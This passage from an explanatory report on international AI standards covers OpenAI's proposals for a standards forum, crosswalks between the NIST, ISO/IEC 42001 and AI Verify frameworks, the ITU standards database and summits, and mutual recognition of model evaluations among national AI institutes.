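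Institutes can develop many methods without anyone's permission, as the Network did when it used publicly available models for most of its joint tests. Legal powers like the EU's would further reduce their dependence on companies. ISO committees also rely on companies for expertise, so leaving the work to them would not avoid this dependence. It is a more serious problem when an institute has to publish a bad result about one company's new model than when it helps write a clause that applies to all companies.

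### OpenAI's proposal for a separate body

In 2026 OpenAI made several proposals for who should set international standards for the most capable AI models. In June, when it helped found the Appia Foundation, it favoured a network of national institutions that would share methods and recognise one another's evidence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in the Financial Times on 1 July and called for a new "US-led international forum". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum, which would include governments and independent experts, would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman cited as precedents aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian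 nuclear energy.

The US has one vote in SC 42, but it would lead Altman's forum. The forum would also give members access to advanced AI, while ISO has nothing comparable to offer countries that adopt its standards. These differences could attract governments quickly, but they would make acceptance elsewhere harder. China is unlikely to join a body led by its main rival, and a poorer country might join for the technology without having much say over the rules.

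The main doubt is whether the standards can be enforced. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can visit an aircraft or a nuclear plant, while companies train AI models in data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that the G7 group of large economies should accept the industry's help with standards only under an enforceable agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers rules closer to those of the US aviation regulator. Anthropic's proposal for the US would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

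Altman suggested that the forum could govern AI companies and guard against an unsafe race. But the only penalty his proposal clearly includes is loss of access to the technology, which would hurt countries and companies that buy AI much more than its developers. The forum would also need evaluation methods that don't exist yet, and would probably have to get them from the institutes or the developers.

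By September OpenAI had changed its emphasis. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) proposes that leading AI companies develop voluntary standards immediately, "with or without government support", alongside mandatory US law. Compatible international standards would follow, because Lehane thinks the US needs credible standards at home before it can lead abroad. This order is quicker, but companies would write the first version and other countries would have to argue for changes afterwards. The standards would also cover when developers should slow or stop their work, which is a much more political subject than how to run a test. Lehane does not mention the forum or say who else would write the international standards.

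## Interoperability: crosswalks, shared evidence and mutual recognition

A company that sells AI in several countries has to deal with several frameworks at once, because governments haven't agreed on one set of rules. Its costs depend on the frameworks' interoperability, meaning how far its work under one counts under another.

Suppose the CV-screening company sells its software in the US and Singapore. The two countries' frameworks could fit together at four levels, each of which asks more of the governments than the one before:

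- *Shared terms.* Both countries mean the same thing by "bias", so the company can describe its career-break test once.
- *Matched requirements.* A table shows the company which Singaporean provision corresponds to each American one.
- *Reusable evidence.* The company runs the test once and gives the same records to assessors in both countries, who each reach their own conclusion.
- *Accepted results.* Singapore accepts an American assessor's conclusion without examining the records again.

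Even the highest level of interoperability lets countries keep different rules, whereas harmonisation makes the rules the same. For example, British visitors can drive in France on a British licence, although the French drive on the other side of the road. France accepts the result of the British driving test but keeps its own traffic rules.

### The four functions of NIST's framework

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another, and many published crosswalks include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That framework divides AI risk management into four functions. The descriptions of the first three below follow NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), and the fourth follows *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* by FPF, a think tank that works on privacy.

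| Function | What it is for | What the CV-screening company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Build a culture of risk management | Make the head of product responsible for AI risks |
| Map | Understand the context and identify the risks in it | Find out that busy recruiters ignore low-scoring CVs |
| Measure | Assess, analyse or track those risks | Run the career-break test |
| Manage | Put resources into dealing with them | Fix the prompt and rescore the affected applicants |

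The functions have 72 subcategories, each a sentence describing an outcome, such as having a way to inventory AI systems. Nobody issues certificates for the framework.

### Who made the crosswalks

NIST publishes a list of crosswalks but did not write most of them. Anyone can submit one, and NIST staff check that it represents the framework accurately and doesn't advertise a product. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* states that listing a crosswalk does not endorse it or imply that either text fully covers the other.

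| Text on the other side | Who made the crosswalk | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft | Undated |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | NIST and IMDA | October 2023; generative AI version in May 2025 |
| AI Guidelines for Business (Japan) | Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST | April and September 2024 |
| Guidebook for trustworthy AI (South Korea) | TTA, a Korean standards association | December 2024 |
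| ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005 | INCITS/AI, the American mirror committee | August 2025 |

NIST's rules for the list require the other text to be free to read online, but the ISO/IEC standards are not. A reader can see the number and title of the matching clause but has to buy the standard to read the clause. The crosswalks also go out of date. Microsoft's crosswalk cites the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* cites an enquiry draft. All of the crosswalks may need updating once NIST finishes revising its framework.

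IMDA describes the Singaporean crosswalk as a step towards reducing "industry's cost to meet multiple requirements". When the generative AI version came out, Singapore's digital minister said it would help businesses meet their AI safety obligations in both countries, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Both frameworks are voluntary, so "obligations" overstates what they require.

The two crosswalks with Japan have the more modest aim of confirming how the two countries' documents relate (Japan AISI, 2024). NIST's *Crosswalk 1* sets their terms side by side. *Crosswalk 2* compares 39 topics and reports differences on six. It marks the other 33 "No differences noted", which a footnote defines as no major conceptual differences, so smaller ones may exist.

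The six differences are the most useful part of the crosswalk between NIST's framework and Japan's guidelines. On taking an AI system out of service, for example, NIST emphasises shutting it down safely, while Japan's guidelines focus on what to tell stakeholders afterwards. A company that followed only NIST's framework might retire its recruitment software safely but never tell past applicants what happened to their data.

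### What one row leaves out

Under Measure 2.6, a subcategory of NIST's framework, an organisation regularly evaluates its AI system for safety risks. The system should be "demonstrated to be safe" before deployment, with the remaining risk within the organisation's tolerance, and it should be able to fail safely.

In the crosswalk on NIST's site, Microsoft pairs this with four parts of ISO/IEC 42001: the clause on carrying out risk assessments, and the guidance on verification and validation, on monitoring, and on event logs.

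NIST's Measure 2.6 describes a property of the system, while the four ISO/IEC 42001 provisions describe what the organisation does. Suppose a warehouse robot is meant to stop if its camera fails. Its maker assesses the risk, tests the robot, monitors it in use and logs every fault, as the four provisions describe. In 3 of 100 tests, however, the robot keeps moving, so it does not reliably fail safely. A customer who took the maker's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that the robot meets Measure 2.6 would be wrong.

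The row also does not show that its entries differ in force. The risk assessment clause is a requirement, the other three entries are Annex B guidance on controls that an organisation can justify leaving out, and NIST's outcome is voluntary.

Some rows in Microsoft's crosswalk are weak. For Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience, it lists seven provisions, including those on staff roles and aligning company policies. It omits the provision on verification and validation, where an organisation would plan its security tests.

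Dhiman argues that crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act obscure three differences that no mapping can remove: the texts have different legal status, govern different things and define risk differently. A crosswalk can therefore show a company where to look in an unfamiliar framework, but the company still has to read what it finds there.

### Why matches don't chain

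Comparing every pair of ten frameworks takes 45 crosswalks, but comparing nine of them with the tenth takes only nine. The other matches must then be inferred, and the inference may not hold, because framework A can match B, and B can match C, without A matching C.

The shortcut fails for fairness. NIST's Measure 2.11 covers evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. Microsoft matches it to the ISO/IEC 42001 provisions on assessing impacts on individuals, groups and societies. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches those provisions to the parts of AI Verify on safety and on social and environmental well-being. A company that followed the first table and then the second would miss AI Verify's section on fairness.

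The direct table in NIST (2023) matches the category that includes Measure 2.11 to six entries on fairness in AI Verify. The generative AI version, NIST (2025), matches four of the five suggested actions under Measure 2.11 to fairness.

Each mapping is reasonable on its own, but fairness is lost when the two are chained together. The AI Verify Foundation placed its fairness checks beside the ISO/IEC controls on the system life cycle, because that is where developers design and test a system. Microsoft placed fairness beside impact assessment, because unfairness is an impact on people.

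The underlying reason is that a match usually means only a partial overlap. Suppose three frameworks have ten requirements each. B shares seven with A, and C shares seven with B. The number that is certain to appear in all three is:

*7 + 7 − 10 = 4*

If a fourth framework shares seven requirements with C, only one requirement is certain to appear in all four frameworks. The real overlap may be larger, but the tables can't show whether it is.

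Chaining does work when each match is complete in one direction. If everyone who meets C also meets B, and everyone who meets B also meets A, then everyone who meets C meets A. Most crosswalks don't record whether a match is complete in this way. NIST has published a method that does, by labelling each pair as equal, overlapping, one containing the other, or unrelated. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies this method to ISO/IEC 42001 and marks some clauses "No Relationship". A company that has to rely on a crosswalk should prefer one with these labels.

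### A database and a summit

International bodies have also tried to coordinate AI standards directly. In 2024 the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement, proposed an exchange for information about these standards. ISO, IEC and ITU took up the idea that October at a summit in India, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*.

The AI Standards Exchange Database opened on 11 July 2025 with more than 700 standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). A year later, ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* gave the total as more than 870, including drafts. SC 42's documents can account for only about a tenth of that. Users can filter the entries by industry and by the human activity that the AI takes over. The database links to pages where people can download or buy the standards, but doesn't hold the standards itself.

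At the launch, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the proliferation of standards, some of which may overlap, often confused governments and industries. The database makes overlaps easier to see, but it doesn't tell users which of two overlapping standards to follow. Resolving an overlap still requires someone to persuade one of the committees to give way.

The second summit took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, with about 270 participants from 49 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces the summit's main product, the Seoul Statement. In it, ISO, IEC and ITU commit to taking account of the social setting in which people use AI, understanding better how standards affect human rights, widening participation, and working with companies on training. According to the introduction, standards and conformity assessment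 enable "interoperability across borders". None of the four commitments deals with matching requirements or recognising results, and none has a deadline.

The follow-up in 2026 was more practical. In July, ITU held a standards track at its AI for Good summit in Geneva, where it announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. THISDAYLIVE's *ITU Set to Build Trust in AI Behaviour, Identity* (2026) lists the group's planned work, which includes common definitions, security benchmarks for agents and a roadmap to coordinate expert groups. NIST had started its own work on agent identity five months earlier. If ITU and NIST agree on the same definitions now, no one will need a crosswalk between them.

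Politics may hinder interoperability. In September 2026 the US president rejected international regulation of AI in a speech to the UN, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). That rules out harmonisation by treaty for now, but it need not prevent interoperability, which lets each country keep its own rules. The president also hoped that other countries would adopt the term "super intelligence". Until they do, CAISI and its partners will use different names for what they test.

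### How far each level reaches

The standards and the institutes are strong in different places.

| Level | ISO/IEC standards | National AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Good within ISO/IEC; some clashes with NIST's definitions | Partial; some methods still have two names |
| Matched requirements | Several crosswalks, of uneven quality | Agreed practices, but few firm requirements to match |
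| Reusable evidence | Good for company records, weaker for test results | Good if institutes share full logs and settings |
| Accepted results | Possible, but apparently without an international agreement for ISO/IEC 42001 | No commitment in the Network's consensus list or first guidance |

For companies, reusable evidence is probably worth more than the two levels below it. Much of AI Verify consists of process checks, in which a company answers yes, no or not applicable and cites evidence such as an internal policy document. The same document can support an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and a review under NIST's framework. Dhiman recommends keeping one store of evidence for all the frameworks but assessing risk separately under each. This avoids the main danger of crosswalks, which is treating verdicts from different frameworks as equivalent.

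Test results are harder to transfer between frameworks. AI Verify also includes technical tests, for example of fairness and robustness, but FPF points out that NIST and IMDA did not map these because NIST's framework has no equivalent testing software. A company can still use the results. For example, one suggested action under NIST's Measure 2.11 is to compare a system's performance across groups, which AI Verify's fairness tests do. But AI Verify sets no pass mark, so an American customer would have to decide whether a result is acceptable.

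The national AI institutes, by contrast, have few formal requirements, but their evidence is detailed enough for another institute to check, as the Singaporean and South Korean institutes did with each other's results.

### Accepting another institute's evaluation

Under mutual recognition of model evaluations, Japan, for example, would accept a British evaluation in place of its own. *Safer together*, a 2024 article based on a report from the think tank The Future Society, proposed this for the Network, arguing that it would avoid repeated tests and save institutes and developers money. The Network's guidance since then has covered how to test but does not oblige members to accept each other's findings. Institutes may already rely on each other's results informally, though this would be hard to see from outside.

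A formal arrangement would need several things that certificates for management systems don't:

- *The same model.* Japan would have to know that the version on sale there is the one the British institute tested, with the same safeguards and settings.
- *Access to the evidence.* Japan would need the full logs, but those from tests on cyberattacks or biological weapons are sensitive, and a developer that let Britain test an unreleased model may not have agreed to share the results with Japan.
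- *A check on the institute.* Accreditation bodies examine one another before they accept each other's work. The institutes have no equivalent, although the joint tests have given them some experience of each other's methods.
- *An expiry rule.* The arrangement would have to say which changes to a model cancel the recognition.

Mutual recognition could prevent a lot of duplicate testing. If ten members each tested the same six new models a year, they would carry out 60 evaluations between them, but with full recognition they would need only six.

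However, some of that duplication is useful. If the rest of the Network had accepted Singapore's first score on the maths test, nobody would have noticed that it was too low. A sensible compromise would be for two institutes to test each model independently and for the others to accept any result the two agree on. That would take 12 evaluations, a fifth of the original number.

*Safer together* also warns against relying too much on partners, because a diplomatic dispute could end the cooperation. The American institute has already stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, even though it had no dispute with its partners. A country that had closed its own testing team to rely on those reports would now have neither the team nor the reports. Smaller countries may have to accept this risk, because their only alternative is no testing.

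Partial recognition would be easier to start with. Kenya could accept another member's English results and spend its own budget on testing in Kiswahili, because safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English and Kenya has better judges for Kiswahili. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly argues for balancing common tests with adaptation to local languages and norms. By its count, 11 jurisdictions now have an AI institute or a similar body, which would be enough to divide the work.

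A country can also accept a measurement without accepting the conclusion drawn from it. If the British institute reports that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, Japan could trust the figure and still consider the model too dangerous to release without further safeguards. According to the *roadmap*, the same evaluations should serve countries with voluntary rules and countries with mandatory ones. Accepting only the measurement is the most realistic form of recognition, because governments have to trust each other's technical work but not each other's judgement about risk.

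### When countries should differ

Divergence between countries is sometimes the right outcome, although it has drawbacks and official statements on AI standards tend to treat it as a problem to solve. For example, the CV-screening company's software has an 84% ratio for applicants with career breaks. One country might allow anything above 80% because it wants employers to adopt the software quickly. Another might require 90% because many of its women leave work to raise children and struggle to return. The software would be legal only in the first country, and neither government would have made a mistake. A single limit would override the choice of at least one of them.

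Differences in law can also change what a test should contain. A common test would mark some correct answers wrong on a prompt like the one about *The Waste Land*. And when every country adopts the same rule, a flaw in it affects all of them, and there is no country with a different rule to compare against.

The strongest reply is that governments can use "different protections" as an excuse to favour local companies. A rule that suits those companies keeps foreign competitors out whether or not it protects anybody. Even differences adopted in good faith are hardest on small firms, which can't afford a compliance team for each market, and their customers may have fewer products to choose from.

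It helps to judge a difference between national rules by what it changes for the people the rules are meant to protect. The choice between an 80% and a 90% limit affects how many applicants with career breaks reach a shortlist, so it is a proper subject for national politics. Applicants gain nothing if the two countries also require the company to run the test on different numbers of CVs and report it on different forms. The governments could agree on one procedure without changing either limit.
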